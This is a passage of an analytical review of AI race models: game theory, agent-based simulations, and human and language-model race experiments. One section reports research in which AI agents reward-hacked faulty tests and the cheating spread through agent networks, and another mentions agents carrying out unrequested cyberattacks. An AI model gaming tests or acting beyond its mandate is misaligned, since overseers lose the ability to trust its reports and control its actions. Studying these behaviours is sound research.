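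Tan's proposed remedies change the payoffs. With D at 100, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would raise the deployment threshold to the level that is best for the two players together. Liability could do the same only if it were set at twice the cost of the catastrophe, and Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much for a global catastrophe. Monitoring would ease the race while both players were far from AGI, but could trigger a rush when one got close.

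### Waiting to learn

In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned to control its risks. A state can deploy early to avoid losing to its rival, or wait and try to learn enough to deploy more safely. Waiting does not offer this benefit in Tan's comparison.

The state that is behind can be the more dangerous one. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard has little chance of winning, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners for a chance of winning, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. A policy of keeping a rival just behind could therefore increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

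Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state is using a cautious version with a 5% risk of disaster because the most powerful version has a 20% risk. If research cuts the powerful version's risk to 12%, the state might switch to it, and the actual risk would rise from 5% to 12%. If research cut the powerful version's risk to below 5%, switching would reduce the actual risk.

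In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) builds a game between the United States and China in stages. It starts as a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Root's final addition is a risk to both countries that accumulates over time, and only this one can create conditions for cooperation to limit the spread of AGI.

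In Root's sequence, repetition doesn't help players cooperate, though game theorists often expect it to because each player can punish the other later. Letting players respond over time therefore does not guarantee restraint. Restraint also depends on what players can do to each other. A threat to speed up can support pacing, but a threat to strike first gives the other side a reason to strike even earlier.

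### The 2026 debate as a test

The debate that Dario Amodei started in September 2026 can be used to check these models' assumptions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

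Most of the models have two players. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all of them kept to it would be 90% with two companies and 74% with six. A single company that broke the limit could set the level of danger for all of them.

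The government is also a player. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026), although the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help both countries learn about accidents, but it wouldn't shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model because it wouldn't reveal whether either country was secretly speeding up.

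Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The game helps explain why rivals might share this suspicion. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, whereas a uniform speed limit would preserve the leader's advantage. With the values used above, a leader one unit ahead earns 65% more than its rival for as long as the gap lasts.

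Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard. Real companies have to estimate it, and Amodei became more worried after the OpenAI incident. Suppose one firm believes the effective hazard is 0.1 and the other believes it is 0.03, with a cutoff of 0.05. The less worried firm will race whatever the other does. Evidence that raised its estimate above the cutoff could make pacing possible, so incidents and risk assessments may matter more than they do in the model. Tan predicts that limited disasters, often called warning shots, won't slow the race because they leave the winner's prize intact. Amodei's response is one counterexample, though it is weak evidence of how governments or less cautious companies would react.

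The assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed looks weaker still. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. On this view, safety research depends on having capable systems to study. AI may also do much of the research, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the time available would still matter.

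Pacing could speed up or slow down safety research, so the cutoff for pacing could fall or rise. Suppose safety advances at 0.5 while firms race. If pacing lets firms move staff to safety research and this raises its speed to 0.7, the cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.03. If slower capability growth instead slows safety research to 0.3, the cutoff rises to 0.07. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei adds that the danger depends heavily on how carefully developers train, test and safeguard their systems. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose only their speed, so they cannot make a system of given capability safer.

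*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to slow down on its own in November 2026. It adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company started using a new model this way every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8% of the cycle, and the proposed legal wait a third to a half. The voluntary wait is therefore a weak test of whether a leader will make a large sacrifice alone.

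It may not have been a sacrifice. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, Parekh notes, and Amodei has long argued that job candidates and customers reward responsible companies, which pushes rivals to copy them. Fudenberg and Koh's payoffs include no such reward. One morning's trading is weak evidence for it, but if the reward exists, firms would slow down at lower levels of risk than the model predicts.

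These games also assume that firms calculate their best strategy exactly and trust their rivals to do the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) relax the second assumption in a different game, where stopping is permanent and ends any further risk. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Both firms can also race forever if monitoring is very noisy, because neither can count on its rival to notice in time if it stops.

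Anthropic's delay might help by making its rivals more confident that it would stop if they did. For that to work, the delay has to set Anthropic back enough that a company planning to race wouldn't imitate it, and two weeks may be too short.

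## Simulating many developers who copy and influence one another

Agent-based models can represent developers that copy one another, whereas racing games usually assume that developers work out their best strategy. In practice, a company that sees a rival skip safety tests and prosper may simply do the same. In an agent-based model, the modeller can also decide which developers watch which.

### How an agent-based model runs

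A typical example comes from Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Their main simulations have 1,000 developers, each linked to some of the others, and run as follows:

1. The program randomly gives each developer one of two fixed rules, which are to always follow safety precautions or to always ignore them.
2. Each developer runs a separate race against every developer it has a link to, and the program adds up its earnings.
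3. The program picks one developer at random, and then one of its neighbours. The developer may switch to the neighbour's rule, and is more likely to do so if the neighbour earned more.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps. A thousand repeats make one generation, and a run lasts 10,000 generations.

The output is the average share of unsafe developers near the end of the run. Chance affects who copies whom, so a single run is weak evidence. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore generated ten networks of each type and ran the simulation 25 times on each network.

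The probability that a developer copies its neighbour is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (neighbour's earnings − own earnings)))

where β measures how much earnings matter. If β is 0, copying is a coin toss. If β is 0.1, a developer copies a neighbour who earns 10 more 73% of the time, and one who earns 10 less 27% of the time. If β is 1, it almost always copies the higher earner and almost never the lower one.

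Models in which successful strategies spread like this are called evolutionary games. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, traces them to John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 work on animal contests. Animals with successful strategies leave more offspring, so those strategies spread without any animal calculating an equilibrium. Among companies, strategies spread through copying instead of inheritance.

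### The SAFE/UNSAFE race

Cimpeanu and colleagues took their race from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers compete for a prize B that takes W rounds of safe development to reach. A developer that plays SAFE pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. One that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. If both finish together, they share the prize. With probability p, an unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses all its earnings.

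Developers also earn small profits during the race. In what Han and colleagues call an early race, the prize is close and so large that these profits and the cost of safety hardly matter. The table shows average earnings per round, in units of B/W.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Developers as a group do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1/2 is more than (1 − p)s/2, which gives

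p > 1 − 1/s

To see which behaviour spreads by copying, suppose half the population is safe, so that each developer meets both types equally often. Safe developers then earn more if

1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which gives p > 1 − 1/(3s)

In a large population, the same condition determines whether a lone safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than a lone unsafe developer is to convert a safe one.

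If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for the group and spreads, and above 78% the same is true of safe development. Between the boundaries, the developers would do better if they all developed safely, but copying leads most of them to develop unsafely. Han and colleagues conclude that an early race needs regulation only in this middle range.

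Unlike the one-decision games, the copying rule can also determine which equilibrium the population reaches. When p is above 67% in this example, all-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria. Safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only if their share of the population is above q/(1 − q), where q = (1 − p)s. This threshold is 82% when p is 70%, and 18% when p is 90%, so a population that starts evenly split will tend to become unsafe in the first case and safe in the second.

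Han and colleagues also tried a conditional strategy, which plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. This strategy doesn't change the early-race boundaries, because an unsafe rival's first-round lead is enough to win the whole prize. But in Fudenberg and Koh's game, the threat to start racing can keep both firms slow, because profits build up over time and a small lead is worth much less.

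### Assumptions behind the boundaries

It seems surprising that the low-risk zone includes a 30% chance of losing everything when s is 1.5. That risk counts as acceptable because unsafe developers win their prizes sooner. Counting earnings per round makes sense if developers start a new race as soon as the last one ends, but a race to superintelligence might happen only once. If earnings are counted per race, s disappears from the table. Safety is then better for the group at any p above zero, but it spreads by copying only if p is above 67%, whatever the speed advantage. An earlier prize is still worth more than a later one, so a realistic lower boundary probably lies between zero and 33%.

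The model also leaves out harm to the public. Han and colleagues tested disasters that wipe out the earnings of safe rivals as well, and found that the early-race boundaries stayed the same. This is a weak test, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one doesn't win the prize anyway and so has almost nothing to lose. Suppose instead that each disaster costs outsiders an amount H. Safety is then better for everyone together if

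p > (1 − 1/s) / (1 + H/B)

If H is ten times the prize, the lower boundary falls from 33% to 3%. The upper boundary stays at 78%, because developers who copy high earners ignore harm to outsiders. The zone that needs regulation therefore runs from 3% to 78%. Counting AI's benefits to users would raise the lower boundary again, but not above 33% if users, like developers, benefit only when no disaster happens.

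*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) finds that punishing all unsafe developers can make the group worse off when the risk is low. It proposes letting developers choose whether to sign a safety pledge and punishing only signatories who break it. Its argument against general penalties applies when the risk is below the lower boundary, so it covers far fewer cases if disasters also harm the public.

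The length of the race can reverse the policy advice. When the prize is very far off, the profits along the way matter more. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each if nobody catches them, before allowing for disaster. Safety is better for the group only if p is above 50%, but the conditional strategy tends to beat the unsafe one once p is above 25%. Retaliation works here because an unsafe developer gains little from a lead of one round. Between 25% and 50%, Han and colleagues would have regulators encourage risk-taking.

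### Networks with a few highly connected developers

So far, every developer has been equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues compared this well-mixed population with three kinds of network.

| Population | Developers | Links | Unsafe behaviour in an early race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 100 | Everyone to everyone | Close to the calculated boundaries |
| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4 each | Almost the same |
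| Scale-free network | 1,000 | 4 on average, but a few developers have many | Much less common in the middle zone |
| Scale-free network with many triangles | 1,000 | 4 on average, but a few developers have many | Less common still |

The program grows a scale-free network by adding developers one at a time, and each newcomer is more likely to link to developers who already have many links. This produces a few highly connected developers, or hubs. In the version with triangles, a newcomer links to two developers who are already linked to each other.

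Each developer on the lattice has four links, which is the average in the scale-free network, and the two networks have about the same number of developers. The improvement must therefore come from the unequal number of links rather than from developers having few neighbours. Giving each developer on the lattice eight neighbours also made little difference.

Hubs influence their neighbours because they run more races and so earn more in total, which leads the neighbours to copy them. Suppose s is 1.5, p is 50% and a hub has 40 links. An unsafe hub earns 40 × 0.75 = 30 while all its neighbours are safe, but only 40 × 0.375 = 15 once they copy it. A safe hub of the same size with safe neighbours earns 40 × 0.5 = 20, so it can overtake the unsafe hub despite earning less at first.

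A safe hub with safe neighbours earns more than an unsafe hub with unsafe ones whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, which is also the condition for safety to be better for the group. Hubs can therefore bring the result of copying closer to the group's interest, but they don't remove the middle zone. Near the zone's lower end, the safe hub's advantage is small, and Cimpeanu and colleagues found that scale-free networks gave little or no improvement there.

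Cimpeanu and colleagues also placed permanently safe developers in the best-connected positions. In an early race with p at 50%, making the hubs permanently safe greatly reduced unsafe behaviour among the other developers. In a long race, one permanently safe developer in the largest hub (0.1% of the population) was usually enough to make everyone safe. In a well-mixed population, making 10% of developers permanently safe had very little effect. The researchers conclude that regulators could focus on a few influential developers and might need fewer rules overall.

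### Would hubs make frontier AI safer?

This conclusion depends on adding up a developer's earnings from all its links. In the example above, the safe hub earns 20 in total, while an unsafe neighbour with two links earns at most 1.5. If developers compare average earnings per link instead, hubs lose their advantage. The safe hub averages at most 0.5, while an unsafe neighbour with only safe contacts averages 0.75, so the hub would tend to copy the neighbour.

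Cimpeanu and colleagues also ran this version, dividing each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours. The results were close to those for well-mixed populations and lattices, so changing only how success is measured removes nearly all of the network effect.

Earlier work on cooperation had found a similar weakness. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda simulated 5,000 players in a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators earn 1 each and a player who exploits a cooperator earns T. Each link also reduced a player's payoff by a fixed amount. This deduction made no difference when all players had the same number of links, since they all lost the same amount, but it had a large effect on scale-free networks.

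| Fee per link | Where scale-free networks still increased cooperation |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.24 | Over a wide range of T |
| 0.3 | T up to 1.4 |
| 0.6 | T up to 1.1 |
| 1 | Nowhere |

When the fee is low, hubs earn the most and other players copy them. With a higher fee, each extra link tends to lose money, so hubs earn less than players with few links and start copying those players.

Whether total or average earnings suit AI depends on what a link represents. Adding up earnings treats each link as a separate race with its own full prize, so a developer with 40 links could win 40 prizes. That might fit a large company that sells different products in many markets. It doesn't fit the race to build the most capable AI, where the leading developers compete for many of the same customers and each has to divide its researchers and chips among its projects. Average earnings seem closer to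 this case.

The number of developers is an even bigger problem. Only a handful of companies are near the frontier, and each can watch all the others, so the network has no hubs in the sense used here. Han and colleagues' version with several teams in each race is more relevant. For N teams, the upper boundary becomes

p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

With s at 1.5, the upper boundary rises from 78% for two teams to 94% for five, while the lower boundary stays at 33%. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. Adding competitors therefore widens the middle zone, whereas adding hubs reduced unsafe behaviour within it.

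Even this formula assumes that the five teams come from a large population. Suppose instead that they are the whole population and all compete in the same race. Whenever some are safe and some are unsafe, the safe teams win nothing and each unsafe team has some chance of the prize. Apart from the small profits that the formula ignores, unsafe teams therefore earn more on average at any p below 100%, and copying makes everyone unsafe even if disaster is 99% likely. A real company would probably notice that copying its rival was almost certain to end in disaster. With so few players, models in which companies reason about the consequences seem more suitable. Copying is more plausible among thousands of smaller firms deciding which safety practices to adopt.

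Cimpeanu and colleagues' advice to concentrate on influential developers could still be right for another reason, which is that the leading companies build the most dangerous systems, whether or not anyone copies them. But the simulations don't support relaxing rules on the grounds that the industry is unequal.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Local influence can be measured directly when the agents are AI systems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents were told not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete properly. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

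Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also planted records with a chosen number of accepted cheats, which gives a cleaner comparison. Cheating rose from 44% when the record contained no accepted cheats to 96% when it contained one. The 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because these agents also read a sentence saying that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Adding that sentence alone had raised cheating sharply in another experiment.

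To study how cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Over several rounds, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A well-mixed model that tracked only the overall share would not capture this difference.

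In the race game, Cimpeanu and colleagues' developers copy whoever earns more, but Vaid's agents often copied cheats that had earned nothing. When an AI reviewer had rejected almost all the cheats that agents saw, 34% of those agents still cheated. One explanation is that a teammate's code showed them a method that worked. Companies might similarly learn how a rival gets around a safety test, which could spread the practice even if the rival gained little from it.

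Vaid's networks can't test the claim about hubs, because every agent had six neighbours. Cheating was somewhat more common when the links were random than when neighbours were also linked to each other (34% against 26%), but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

The results also depended heavily on the AI model. All 84 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of cheating, even when they could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also kept cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. These experiments are good evidence that AI agents can influence their neighbours, but weaker evidence about companies, which have managers, lawyers and reputations to protect. A model of influence between developers would need separate data on how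 often they copy one another's safety practices.

### Firms run by a language model

A modeller can have a language model make the agents' decisions instead of writing a rule for each agent. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* to study whether insurance would lead more firms to adopt AI. Their agents are 300 firms that buy AI rather than build it. The firms choose among four AI vendors and can buy cover from four private insurers or, as a last resort, from a fifth insurer.

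The simulation covers 300 days in 100 rounds. In each round, firms see up to three vendors, recent losses and how many of their neighbours use AI. Yuan and colleagues use the language model Qwen3-8B to decide whether each firm adopts AI or seeks insurance. To estimate losses, they had an AI agent perform about 68,000 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, and assigned a monetary value to its mistakes.

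They ran the simulation three times with insurance and three times without.

| Average at the end | No insurance | Insurance | Insurance, with fixed rules instead of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% |
| Insured firms | 0% | 82.1% | 41.4% |
| Bankrupt firms | 4.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |

Replacing the language model with fixed rules changed the results about as much as removing insurance did. The firms with fixed rules had access to the same policies but bought far fewer. The size of insurance's benefit therefore depends on a decision process that nobody has checked against real firms. This comparison covers only the insured market, so it doesn't show whether insurance would also help firms with fixed rules. The bankruptcy figures also rest on few cases, with 13 failures in the three runs without insurance and 4 in the three with it.

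Yuan and colleagues ran many validation tests, but some mainly confirm that the program runs as written. They found that firms saw only three vendors at a time, which the program enforces, and that firms strongly preferred cheaper policies. The second result was almost guaranteed, because the language model decides whether a firm looks for insurance, but a fixed formula that penalises high prices then picks the policy.

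Other tests compare the results with patterns from outside the simulation. Simulated adoption follows an S-shaped curve, as it does for many real products. Many models produce this curve, including the simple word-of-mouth equation from system dynamics, so the match does little to help choose between them. The order of adoption is somewhat more informative. Large firms were ahead of medium firms, and medium ahead of small, in 61% of the later rounds, compared with the 17% expected by chance. European statistics on AI use suggest the same order.

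The main result, that insurance increases adoption, is partly built into the model. The program accepts a firm's decision to adopt only if the language model's score is above a threshold, and the formula lowers that threshold slightly when insurance is available. The formula also gives less weight to neighbours' use of AI without insurance. Running the simulation without these two adjustments would show how much of the nine-point increase comes from them. Yuan and colleagues varied seven other features, such as prices and the number of links, and insurance increased adoption every time, but every run used the same decision process.

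Researchers could validate some parts of the simulation now, by giving managers the same information as the simulated firms and comparing their choices, or by comparing the simulated losses with real claims. The effect of insurance is harder to check before a market for it exists. Yuan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Ghana in which farmers with rainfall insurance made riskier investments, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

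The Ghana result could also point to a danger that the simulation leaves out, because the simulated firms never become less careful once insured. In the SAFE/UNSAFE race, suppose a disaster is 80% likely and an insurer repays half of an unsafe developer's losses. Before premiums, the developer faces the same expected loss as it would with a 40% risk and no insurance. With s at 1.5, this lower expected loss moves the race from the zone where safety spreads to the zone where unsafe behaviour spreads. Insurers could prevent this by charging unsafe developers much higher premiums, but only if they can tell which developers are unsafe.

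## How people and language models behave in simulated races

Real developers may not calculate best replies or copy each other in the way a modeller assumes, so a race model can be wrong even when its mathematics is right. Researchers have started to test both assumptions by having people, and more recently language models, play simulated races.

### An AI race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), and 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 unit each for the round and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe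 one 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who finished behind kept their small earnings and faced no risk of a setback.

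The table compares the average earnings from fixed strategies with what participants did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56% |

Participants did not play more safely at 90% risk than at 60%, even though the higher risk cuts the earnings of two unsafe players by three quarters. Participants had first chosen among six gambles, and those who chose riskier ones were no more likely to play Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted both effects before collecting any data.

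People did choose Unsafe more often at the 10% risk level, but the groups are hard to compare. The researchers added the 10% version later, after behaviour had not matched their original model, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. The differences between risk levels are not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

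### Responding to the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han found little effect of risk, then looked at how each choice depended on the race so far. These analyses were exploratory, meaning they had not committed to them in advance. Participants responded most clearly to the rival's last move. If a participant was level with the rival and had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

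The size of this response is uncertain. In another regression, which allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, the coefficient is less than half as large and just short of statistical significance, so some of the apparent response may come from differences between pairs.

The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind would raise a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from, say, 50% to about 57%. This estimate is barely statistically significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play it again. This may be because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who were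 inclined to play Unsafe anyway. An experiment that gave some players a head start at random would separate the effect of being ahead from that inclination.

Players in the one-decision games cannot respond to a rival's speed or to their own position in the race. Neither can the developers in Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulations, because their behaviour is fixed for the whole race. Han and colleagues' copying strategy always opens with Safe, whereas many participants opened with Unsafe and then reacted. Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond to both a rival's speed and their own position, so the experiment favours dynamic games on this point. However, those firms calculate far more than the participants seem to have done.

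### What the four-strategy model reproduces

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, after opening with Safe in one case and Unsafe in the other. Strategies spread by the same copying rule as in Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulations, and β again sets how much earnings matter.

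With β at 2, the model predicts unsafe play of about 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels, which is very different from the human data. The best fit has β at 0.01 and more random switching between strategies. It reproduces the broad pattern in the human data, where unsafe play is highest at 10% risk and differs little between 60% and 90% risk.

This is a modest success. At this value of β, a player who sees someone earning 50 units more copies them only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If all four strategies were equally common, half of all moves would be Unsafe, so a model in which earnings barely matter already comes close to the observed 56% to 64%. The model also leaves out the effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han treat the two copying strategies as rough substitutes for it.

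In the model, always playing Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can play Unsafe once and then Safe for the rest of the race. In a nine-round race, the rival then wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%. At that maximum, the only equilibrium strategy is to open with Safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, this leaves a player permanently half a step behind, which is an advantage because only winners suffer setbacks. This result should not be applied to AI catastrophes, because losing a real race would not protect a company from a disaster that harmed everyone.

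### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reported how language models play the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). A model can return a valid move without understanding the race, so they first tested comprehension, using 685 answers from the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
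| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

A player that can't keep track of who is ahead can't be reasoning about its position, even if its moves look sensible. Rewording the game also changed Qwen's choices. One test replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and varied the story around the game. The story affected how Qwen played when P stood for Safe, but not when Q did.

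Pham and colleagues compared people with seven other models, each playing against a copy of itself. Larger models may well pass the comprehension test, but the researchers did not run it on these seven. The table shows how often each population chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The last column gives the share of predictive weight that a statistical model placed on the rival's last move when forecasting a player's next choice.

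| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight on the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% (misleading, as explained below) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but it hardly responds to its rival. Claude Opus 5 averages 33%, but almost none of its games are near that figure. It nearly always plays Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10% and almost never does when it is 90%. Both copies do this, so the rival's last move indicates the risk level, and the model's 43% is therefore not evidence of reciprocity. At those two risk levels, its choices are also the ones that earn the pair more in the fixed-strategy table above. On this evidence, Opus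 5 fits the game-theoretic assumption that players respond to payoffs better than people do.

People's play varied far more than the language models' play. Pham and colleagues grouped similar games into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. For GPT-5-nano, 95% of games fell into three patterns, all of them mostly safe. A simple classifier correctly identified 97% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's games but only 33% of people's, because human games resembled those of several different models. Simulating an industry with many copies of one model would therefore remove most of the variety that agent-based modelling is meant to represent.

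Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, but only with two models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so these figures can't isolate the effect of competition. With its standard instructions, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the instructions described a risk-seeking executive, it took fewer risks when it was last (50%) than when it was leading (63%). The researchers suspect the same problem as in the human data, that unsafe players become leaders.

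### Role-playing governments and companies

In the role-playing exercise *Intelligence Rising*, players can take actions that no modeller listed in advance. Usually, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, a team divides up its AI research effort and takes up to two policy actions that it devises itself and can keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

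*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on three facilitators' experience of 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players included students and staff of AI companies and think tanks. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance.

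The facilitators repeatedly saw teams steal one another's research and companies urge governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves until late in the game. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop that AI jointly, and when they did, someone often broke the agreement in secret. Pausing before AI reached that level often led to better outcomes, but no team that was ready to deploy ever delayed over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator almost always offered the choice.

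The 43 games are not a random sample of real situations, so the absence of any delay in them can't be turned into a real-world probability. If they were such a sample, and all had reached this choice, the chance of a delay would be below about 7%, with 95% confidence. But the teams had victory conditions to meet, and players faced no real consequences for destroying the world. The designers also deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, and built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

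The evidence also depends on very few people, because the same three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, exchanged lessons between games and wrote the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Counts of how often something happened would therefore partly reflect their rulings and memories. Real companies have also behaved differently in less extreme circumstances. For example, OpenAI paused training twice in 2026.

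### A prototype with language models as the laboratories

*AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) automates a similar exercise. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each play the company that made them, within a simulated United States or China. Each turn represents a year, and companies choose up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power or lobbying their government. Panels of language models check the moves, score the companies and adjust the two countries' values.

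In dozens of three-year runs, the simulated world scored higher on prosperity when the companies exchanged messages. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L present this as a preliminary observation from a proof of concept, and there are good reasons for caution. Claude, GPT and Gemini models serve as the judges and as three of the four players. The companies' strategies depended heavily on how much weight the scoring formula gave to alignment relative to resources. The available actions don't include safety research, binding agreements or pauses, so the prototype can't yet show whether companies would choose them.

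### Can these players stand in for executives and governments?

The volunteers played for a £2 prize against a stranger, with two minutes for each decision. An AI company executive has months to decide, has advisers, shareholders and a reputation to consider, and will deal with the same rivals again. These differences could make executives more careful or less. Their staff could do the payoff calculations that the volunteers may have skipped, but the volunteers knew the exact risk, and no AI company does. I don't expect the 56% figure to hold outside this game.

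The finding that players respond to a rival's last move is more likely to hold outside the experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that such strategies are among the most common in experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the finding doesn't rest on one sample of volunteers. Laboratory experiments also let researchers change one feature of a race while keeping the rest fixed, which nobody can do with real companies. If a theory fails with two players, known payoffs and known risks, its defenders need to explain why it would work better in a messier setting. Repeating the game with officials and AI company staff would directly test how much the choice of players matters.

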